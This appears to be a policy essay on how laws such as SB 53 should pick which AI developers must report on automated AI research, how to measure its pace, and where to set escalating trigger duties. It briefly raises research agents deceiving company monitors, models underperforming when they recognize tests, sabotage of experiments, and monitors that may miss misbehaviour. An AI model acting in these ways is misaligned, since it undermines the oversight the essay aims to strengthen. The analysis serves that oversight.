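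It is also unclear who is responsible for a model that two companies built. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 10^25 more. The finished model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

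In a CSET summary of early workshops on frontier regulation, Toner and Fist predicted that developers would count compute creatively if strict rules depended on it. They compared this to splitting bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold at which American banks must report them. A law that explicitly covered synthetic data and shared training runs would at least make such accounting harder to defend.

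### When a developer's most useful models fall below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning. Many used "considerably less". Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability.

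"Most" implies that some Claude models passed 10^26, and Nesov guesses that these are the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and the company's revenue makes it a large one. But the law's transparency reports, quarterly summaries of internal use and incident reports cover only "frontier models", meaning those that individually exceed the threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but doesn't require it.

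This matters for automated research. Suppose model A, the in-house research agent in the earlier example, took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and its successor B will take 2 × 10^26. The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training B. A is still not a frontier model, so the company can leave it out of the quarterly summary even though A is writing B's training code. If A deceived the company's monitors, the company would not have to report that either. A developer-based definition would avoid this by using the threshold only to identify the company, which would then have to report on every model it uses for AI research.

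None of SB 53 would apply to a company that kept all its models below 10^26 training FLOPs, however large its revenue. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this threshold can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also says the Hugging Face attack fell outside regulation because regulators rely on this threshold, though California's high bar for harm would probably have excluded the attack anyway. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

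### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. A capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, well below even the EU's threshold.

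Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate implies that efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year, so a tenfold cut would last about 28 months. Reason Foundation uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, and at that rate the cut would last more than four years. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms. If he is right, a compute threshold will go out of date fastest when companies are automating the most research, which is when a regulator most needs their reports.

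Developers can also train a model with less compute and then use more compute to generate each answer. Training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate answers.

Legislators also have to decide whether the threshold should cover models at the current cutting edge or models above some fixed level of risk, a distinction made by Toner and Fist. A threshold for the cutting edge normally has to rise as companies train larger models, while one for a fixed level of risk has to fall as training gets more efficient. The cutting edge is a better fit for a duty to report on automated research, which is meant to show regulators how companies are building the next generation of models. Even so, raising the threshold on a schedule would be risky. Transformer reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, so a threshold that rose with the earlier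 trend could have missed it.

### Testing what the model can do

A capability threshold would avoid this problem by measuring the model's abilities directly. The difficulty is that individual tests soon become too easy. Ho and colleagues get around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and then find the values that best fit the known scores using

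score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On WinoGrande, an easy benchmark with D set to 0 and α to 1, the formula predicts about 83% for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). Harder benchmarks separate the two models much more clearly, and the common scale uses both kinds.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and in late 2025 the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four to five months of progress. A law could cover any developer whose best model was within, say, 0.55 units of the best public one. This threshold would rise as the best public model improved, and it would include a company that had trained its model very efficiently.

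However, a developer can't know its model's score until it has trained the model, and outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company. A regulator would have to rely on the developer for the score that determines whether the developer must report. A single overall score also hides specialization, so a model with a middling score could still be excellent at AI research. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

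A narrower test of research ability would be more relevant, and Chan and colleagues suggest something like it for deciding which companies should have stronger duties. But such tests are becoming less reliable. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A model might also underperform if it recognizes a test. For now, a high score is a good reason to cover a developer, but a low score is a weak reason to exempt one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) likewise starts with compute and money and says a capability threshold may make sense later.

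### Regulating the company instead of the model

Reports on automated research mostly concern how a company operates, including who reviews its code, who approves its training runs and how it supervises its agents. These practices aren't specific to one model and can change while a model stays the same, so it is more natural to regulate companies than individual models. Revenue and research spending are also easier to check than capability, since many companies already have audited accounts, and a developer can't avoid a revenue test by training more efficiently.

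But a revenue threshold can take effect late, because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure and AI companies can grow very fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to about $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German investment article. A start-up with $50 million of revenue in 2026 growing at that rate would earn about $600 million in 2027, but would not face the heavier duties until 2028. A company that used its models only for its own research might have no revenue at all.

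A spending test would cover that company if it spent enough. Anthropic's current proposal has a threshold of either $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending or $500 million in AI revenue. Its earlier proposal, described in PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models*, had thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending.

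Regulators would then have to define AI research spending. A cloud company may use the same chips for customers and experiments, and the same engineers may work on a product and a new model. Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which is how to decide which uses of compute a cap should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and they would rather count too much than too little. Counting too much is easy to accept when companies only have to file a report, but harder if the same definition is later used to impose limits on them.

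A revenue test can also miss start-ups funded by large companies. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines by control, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But if a start-up received billions of dollars and most of its chips from a large technology company that didn't control it, only the start-up's own revenue would count. A spending test would count what the start-up spent.

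Foreign developers of open-weight models are the hardest case. A revenue threshold may miss them, because a company that lets anyone download its models may earn little from them, and American officials may have no reliable accounts to inspect. A compute threshold may miss them too. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers also reuse efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and a developer six and a half months behind could reuse all of that gain, it could use about 7.6 × 10^25 operations to match a model that had taken 2 × 10^26.

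A law could claim jurisdiction over a foreign developer that does business locally, but regulators would find it harder to check the developer's account of its internal research. Toner and Fist suggest making cloud providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. That might reveal a foreign developer training on American-owned chips, but not one using its own data centre.

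### Using automation itself as the threshold

A law about research automation could apply to companies that have automated a lot of their research. This criterion matches the concern most closely, but it is a poor way to choose who reports because only the company knows the figure and there is no agreed way to calculate it. The figure can also change quickly. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising them only at a high level, and that by August the figure was 26%. A company that checked its status once a year could miss a change like this entirely.

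A threshold based on automation would also pick out the wrong companies. A five-person start-up might have agents write all its code and run all its experiments on small models, and so look more automated than Google. A frontier developer could stay below the threshold by having engineers approve agents' work after barely reading it. Automation is more useful as something covered companies report, and perhaps as a reason to ask some of them for more information.

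### Combining the tests

SB 53 already uses both compute and revenue to determine which developers have its heavier duties. The July FRONTIER Act's strictest requirements apply only above very large revenue and AI spending thresholds, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's first reading of it in *AI #179 Part 2*. Anthropic's proposal applies only to developers that exceed 10^25 operations and meet either of its two financial tests. The invented developers below show how much these combinations matter. "Company size alone" means Anthropic's financial tests without the compute requirement.

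| Developer | California: 10^26 and $500 million revenue | EU: 10^25 | Company size alone | Anthropic: 10^25 and company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer with $5 billion in AI revenue; largest model 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending; model 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient start-up with no revenue and $200 million in research spending; model 8 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
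| Retailer with $2 billion in AI research spending; only small models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign open-weight developer with $100 million in AI revenue and $400 million in research spending; model 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes, if it offers the model there | No | No |

Anthropic's combination works better than California's for the first two developers, and its compute test sensibly leaves out the retailer. But its minimum company size also excludes the foreign developer, which the EU's simpler rule would cover. Neither rule covers the efficient start-up, whose model could match one trained with almost 5 × 10^25 operations a year earlier.

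The wording of a combined test also matters. Anthropic's framework defines a covered developer, whereas Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the rules should apply "only to models" above 10^25. The policy's wording would bring back the problem with model A whenever a company's research agents were smaller than the models it sold. Even the framework's proposed risk reports would include internal models only if they were substantially riskier than those outside customers use, so the reports could still omit an ordinary model that did most of a company's research.

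The best starting point for reports on automated research is probably a developer-based rule with a 10^25 minimum and a threshold for either revenue or research spending. The rule would cover every model the company uses for that research. A regulator could then add a developer with a small budget whose public model came close to the frontier. Toner and Fist describe this approach, a narrow rule with extra criteria to bring in more models, and the opposite one, a broad rule from which companies can seek exemption. A broad rule would be a poor basis for limits on research, because small developers would have to prove they were harmless before continuing, but it is more appealing when the only duty is to file a short confidential form.

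Under either approach, someone must be able to change the thresholds. California's department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold that takes a year to amend will by then be six times too high for the capability it was meant to cover.

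## How well the pace of automation can be measured

A reporting law has to specify what developers measure as well as which developers must report. The share of research done by AI systems is not a reliable guide to the pace of research, because a company could hand nearly all its work to agents and speed up only slightly. Developers have begun to publish figures on the share, but the best public estimate of the pace covers only Anthropic and has a wide margin of error.

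### Fourteen possible metrics

In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how easily a company could collect each one and how sensitive the result would be. They think no single metric is reliable, so they want companies to track several together.

| Metric | Ease of collecting | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | High | Low |
| Comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
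| Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
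| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI systems subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| List of what agents may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

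Tests of research skill add little work because developers already run them. The tasks include fixing software, running machine-learning experiments and replicating published papers. A rising score is an early sign that agents could take over more work, but the tasks have clear goals, which real research often lacks. The tests also soon become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce the results in one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. In METR's test of long tasks, Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A developer can also mislead by publishing only the scores that suit it.

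The fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score is closer to a measure of pace. A company can estimate it from models it has already trained, though a precise figure may require training more. The metric doesn't show what caused the fall, since better data or larger training runs can also raise efficiency.

Pretraining loss is another possible measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company whose progress came mostly from that stage would look slower than it was.

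Controlled comparisons give better evidence of whether people still contribute. Experimenters give matching tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. If the AI systems working alone do best, people are adding little to that kind of work. These studies are slow and expensive because they need skilled participants and fixed rules for how the mixed teams cooperate. Participants' skills also vary, which makes results hard to compare from year to year.

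Surveys cost almost nothing, and a company could add questions about AI's part in a decision to the form that approves a training run. But respondents can easily slant their answers. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate how much an AI system influenced a big decision. Surveys may also miss fully automated tasks, because people may no longer think of a task as part of their job once agents have taken it over.

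Oversight takes the most work to measure. To count defects, a company has to take random samples of code changes, data analyses and training logs, and record who or what reviewed each one and when any fault was found. To test its defences, it has to build a safe copy of its research systems and instruct a model to sabotage experiments there. Both kinds of figure depend on the company's effort, since a company that searches less will find fewer defects and incidents, and one that plants sabotage that is easy to detect will catch more of it. Software that tracks how researchers divide their time between doing work and checking it would produce figures that are harder to skew, but staff may object to it on privacy grounds. Listing what agents may do without approval takes much less work, since companies have to set those permissions anyway, but a rule that requires approval may have little effect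 in practice.

Accountants can calculate compute's share of research spending from records a company already keeps. The share should rise as agents replace paid staff, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on compute for research and $1 billion on everything else, a compute share of 75%. If it spends another $2 billion on one very large training run, the share rises to 83% without any change in who does the research. How the company allocates its computing power is more informative, because growth in the amount that goes to its own agents is a fairly direct sign of automation. But companies guard that figure closely and may categorize computing jobs differently from one another. Headcount can even rise as automation advances, since people may become more valuable while a few tasks still depend on them.

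Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reporting to governments start with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute and compute's share of spending. They suggest governments might collect these as industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but wouldn't let a regulator tell which company's figures had changed.

### Epoch AI's scale

The research group Epoch AI has a scale for grading how much of a research task AI does, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the levels that matter most for recent figures. Take an invented task, finding out why a training run has become unstable and repairing it:

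- At AL0, an engineer reads the logs, finds the fault and writes the repair without AI.
- At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), the engineer tells an agent which logs to examine and what to try. The agent does large parts of the work, but the engineer picks the likeliest explanation and fits the pieces together.
- At AL4 ("AI leads"), the engineer asks the agent to make the run stable again. The agent finds the fault, writes a repair and tests it while the engineer supervises.
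- At AL5, the agent notices the problem, decides that it needs fixing, repairs it and puts the repair into use with nobody involved.

AL1 and AL2 cover smaller amounts of help. The scale is easy to understand and doesn't depend on counting lines of code. But the border between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely someone directed the agent, and two graders could disagree about how to grade a long task in which an engineer stepped in twice. "Supervises" can also mean anything from careful reading to an occasional glance, so regulators can learn little about the quality of supervision from a rise from AL3 to AL4.

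### What companies have published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI systems do, how well people and monitors oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It uses Epoch's scale for the first measurement. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, so close to two-thirds was at AL3, with a person still directing it closely.

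Anthropic produced these figures with a prototype index built from internal work records, including Slack messages. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks any frontier developer could do the same with its own data and have a third party validate the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Work records may also be biased toward agents' work, because agents leave extensive logs while researchers can settle important questions in conversation and write nothing down.

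Measurement bias is less likely to explain the steep rise than to distort the exact level. If Anthropic graded its work the same way in February and August, a consistent bias would affect both figures and would be unlikely to produce a rise from less than 1% to 26% on its own. A change in the method or in how staff record their work could still distort the trend, so a reporting law should require companies to recalculate old figures whenever they change the method.

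The other two measurements are less direct. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

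OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, measures an amount of effort, and its meaning depends on the definition of an agent workday. Eight hours of an agent's running time could produce far more or far less than a person does in a day. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's remark that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a company counted whole sessions as working time, and its agents waited that much, 5.7 agent workdays would contain only about 1.1 workdays of activity.

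The two companies' headline figures therefore don't show which has automated more. OpenAI's agents could be doing thousands of workdays of closely directed work, while Anthropic's could be leading a quarter of the research but running for much less time. A regulator could compare the companies if both graded the same list of tasks on Epoch's scale and counted agent time the same way.

### How an average can hide a fully automated project

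Suppose a company has 20 equal-sized lines of research, all at AL3, and then lets agents run one of them without human involvement. The company's average level rises from 3.0 to 3.1, and the share of work at AL4 or above rises from zero to 5%. Either change would look minor in a quarterly report, but the automation could be the most important fact about the company if that line designs the tests every new model must pass.

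Anthropic's 26% could likewise mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the work on every team, or nearly all the work on a few teams and almost none on the others. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any subset of the work it measured. That is more informative than the average, but how much more depends on how small the subsets are, since one subset can contain many projects, some more automated than others. Pistillo and colleagues point to one Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little that mattered except set the direction.

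In addition to the average, a company could report the share of each team's work at each level and list any AL5 projects separately. A more detailed breakdown would reveal more about the company's research plans, so it might send that only to the regulator. The law could also require separate figures for a few activities, such as producing training data, setting the reward signal and testing the next model.

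### Why the share of work is not the pace

Imagine a research project that takes 100 days. Agents take over steps that used to fill 90 of those days and do them ten times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed. The automated part now takes 9 days and the human part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster, not ten times. In general, if AI takes over a share p of the original time and does that part s times faster, then

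overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Amdahl's law gives companies a reason to remove human steps. It also means that the same figure for automation can correspond to very different speeds.

| Share of the original time automated | Speed-up of that part | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
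| 99% | 100 times | 50 times |

This works only if the share is a share of time. If agents did nine out of ten tasks, but those nine had taken only half of the original time, the first row would apply and the project would run less than twice as fast. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing about pace from a company that reports "90% automated" without explaining what the 90% is a share of.

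The last two rows are more worrying, because moving from 90% to 99% raises the reported share by nine points but makes the whole project more than five times faster than it was at 90%. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last activity that needs people, such as choosing the research direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A regulator should therefore ask companies how much work agents do, which steps are still delayed because they need people, and how long those delays last.

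Real research doesn't follow the formula exactly. Steps overlap, and a company with faster agents may run more experiments instead of finishing the same ones sooner. Experiments also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't supply more of them. Measuring a company's actual pace therefore requires looking at its results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the pace of automation. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on running agents, and they interviewed about 15 people.

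In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR gives this figure "with high uncertainty" and would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence is mainly a trend in benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

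That interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveats that the speed-up may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figure look too large. METR also thinks the true figure could be higher if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

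METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic moves at twice its old pace with that help and would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One may be the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of these models, which improved two to three times as fast as others.

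For outsiders, the 80% figure is the weakest of METR's main findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. The acceleration is better supported, though anyone without the unreleased models' scores would have underestimated it. Infobae notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

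Anthropic's own statements were also on the low side. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers would have learned more from the number and its margin of error than from "less than two", although that was a defensible description of 1.97.

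METR's work is good evidence that outsiders can measure pace well enough to notice a doubling. It doesn't show that they could reliably distinguish a 1.8-fold increase from a 2.2-fold one, or repeat the measurement every quarter. The assessment took 11 weeks, and a change in a benchmark trend becomes clear only after several new models. If the pace of progress doubled again, a regulator relying on this method might not be sure until months later.

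### Whether staff can judge their own productivity

Surveys are a quicker alternative, but they are reliable only if people can tell how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR tested this with experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI and recorded how long all the tasks took. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa 2026).

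The tools in that trial are now outdated, since the developers used models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Inexperience with AI also explains part of the gap. METR later tried to measure the effect again but could not run a proper trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Participants in a later METR survey reported an average gain of around two times. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, since the developers were wrong about whether AI helped, not just how much.

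In March 2026, the median answer in an internal Anthropic survey was that AI had raised output fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by October, staff using the best internal model put their gain at around 12 times in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

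Even an accurate answer needs converting into a pace for the whole company, and experts disagree widely about how. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this. Its author guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. Kwa, who works at METR, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55, so about 3.5 times would do. If each relationship is a simple power, the same survey answers lead to very different conclusions:

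| Gain per researcher needed to double progress | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive | Pace if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 3.5 times (Kwa) | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |

METR's estimate of about two falls between the values in the first two rows of the last column. Either the staff overstated their gains, or extra labour helps less than Redwood and Kwa assume.

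Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from METR's doubling to estimate how much more productive researchers must have become. A model's capabilities depend on both its software and its training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate while compute grew at its old rate. Finding software improvements takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Under other plausible assumptions, the multiple could be as low as four. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her guess for today to about ten.

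She finds this matches the staff's 12 surprisingly well. The agreement is suggestive, but her answer could easily have been half or twice as large, and the polls are too weak to confirm it.

Code output is a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. Total output per researcher then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The result barely changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than Kwa assumes.

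The estimate changes more if the new code is worth less. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting by a factor from the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher to between 1.8 and 2.1 times, which would make research only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Staff may also write code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in an earlier post that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written might be less than twice as productive. Kwa still thinks a more than twofold gain per researcher is likely, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

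A regulator should therefore ask for the survey questions, raw answers and code counts, as well as the single speed-up figure the company calculates from them. Companies could also run a trial that their staff would accept, because nobody would have to work without AI. Each time a new internal model is ready, a company could give it to a random half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. The difference in finished work between the two groups would show how much the new model had added.

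## Where to set trigger levels and how to revise them

Even with good measurements, a regulator has to decide which reading should trigger a further duty. If the trigger level is too low, it will cause false alarms, and a company may have to pay for an audit or stop a training run although its research was safe. If the level is too high, the regulator may miss a real danger. Lowering the level makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, so the best level depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

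### Cheap duties early, costly duties late

Let p be the probability that a company's research is dangerous, given its latest figures. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. If the regulator imposes the duty, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p) × C_f. If it does nothing, the expected cost of a miss is p × C_m. The duty is therefore worth triggering when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

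Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion. Extra reports that cost $1 million are worth requiring once p passes about 0.1%, but a pause that costs $500 million is worth ordering only once p passes 33%. Regulators should therefore impose cheap duties early, on weak evidence, and wait for stronger evidence before imposing costly ones.

This assumes that the duty would prevent the whole loss, which an extra report can't do by itself, so C_m should include only the loss the duty would avert. If the reports averted 1% of the $1 billion, they would be worth requiring above 9%, which is still well below the figure for the pause.

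Much of the disagreement over limits is about C_m and C_f. Someone who thinks automated research could end in human extinction will set C_m so high that almost any p justifies a pause, while someone who expects ordinary software failures may never want more than an audit. C_f is disputed too, because a pause at one company may let a less careful rival take the lead.

Estimating p is just as hard. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask what value of an automation metric would indicate excessive risk. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published figures would trigger limits.

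### Allowing for delay

A duty takes effect some time after a company's figures cross the trigger level. If they cross it just after the company files a quarterly report, the regulator may not find out for three months. If the regulator then takes a month to check the figures and gives the company another month to comply, the total delay is five months.

The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly six months. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the share follows a standard S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. On this curve, the odds (the AI-led share divided by the rest) grow by the same factor every month. They went from 1/99 to 26/74, which is growth by a factor of about 35 overall, or about 1.8 each month.

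When AI leads 50% of the research, the odds are 1 to 1. Five months later they are about 19 to 1, or a share of 95%, so a trigger set at 50% would take effect when AI was already leading nearly all the research. To act by the time the share reaches 50%, the regulator would need to set the trigger at about 5%, where the odds are 1 to 19.

The answer changes a good deal if growth slows or the regulator works faster.

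| Assumption | Share when a 50% trigger takes effect | Trigger needed to act by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve as above, five-month delay | 95% | 5% |
| Same rise in five months instead of six | 97% | 3% |
| Odds grow at half the monthly rate | 81% | 19% |
| Odds grow at a quarter of the monthly rate | 68% | 32% |
| Straight line, 25 points every six months | 71% | 29% |
| S-curve as above, one-month delay | 64% | 36% |

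The second row is included because Chan and colleagues date the rise from March to August, a span of five months. Growth could well slow, since the remaining work includes choosing research directions, where AI systems have been weakest. Two readings aren't enough to tell which row is right. There is also no evidence that danger begins at 50% specifically.

A trigger at 5% would also come too late for Anthropic, which passed that level before August. A law passed in 2027 would impose the duty on the day it took effect. For the leading companies, shortening the delay is therefore more useful than lowering the level. Monthly reports, an auditor appointed in advance and a rehearsed pause plan could bring the delay closer to the one month in the last row.

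### A ladder of duties

A law can link cheap duties to costly ones, so that each duty produces the evidence for deciding whether the next one applies. The costs in the table below are invented, and the last column gives examples of what might trigger each duty.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Loss averted if the danger is real | Worth triggering above | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the regulator | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% | AI leads 5% of research |
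| Monthly reports | $2 million | $200 million | 1% | That share doubles in a quarter |
| Independent audit | $20 million | $500 million | 4% | Two measures worsen together |
| Human approval of major steps | $300 million | $2 billion | 13% | Audit finds that reviewers miss many planted faults |
| Six-week pause | $2 billion | $5 billion | 29% | Company can't show that it would detect sabotage |

An auditor's findings trigger the two most costly duties, because an automation figure alone is unlikely to justify either. Suppose the figures suggest a 5% chance that a company is dangerous, which is enough for an audit but far too low for a pause. Suppose also that audits give a bad result for 80% of dangerous companies and 10% of the others. A bad result would then raise the chance of danger to about 30%, just enough for the pause in the table, while a good result would lower it to about 1%.

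Penalties for repeated failure can work in a similar way. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a failed audit should halt only the affected piece of work, but that a pattern of failures should suspend the responsible unit's authority to release anything.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in such a close race. A compulsory pause for every leading developer would harm each of them less, since none would fall behind the others.

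Some duties may be light enough to need no trigger. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait delays some harmless models, but nobody has to agree on a measurement before it applies.

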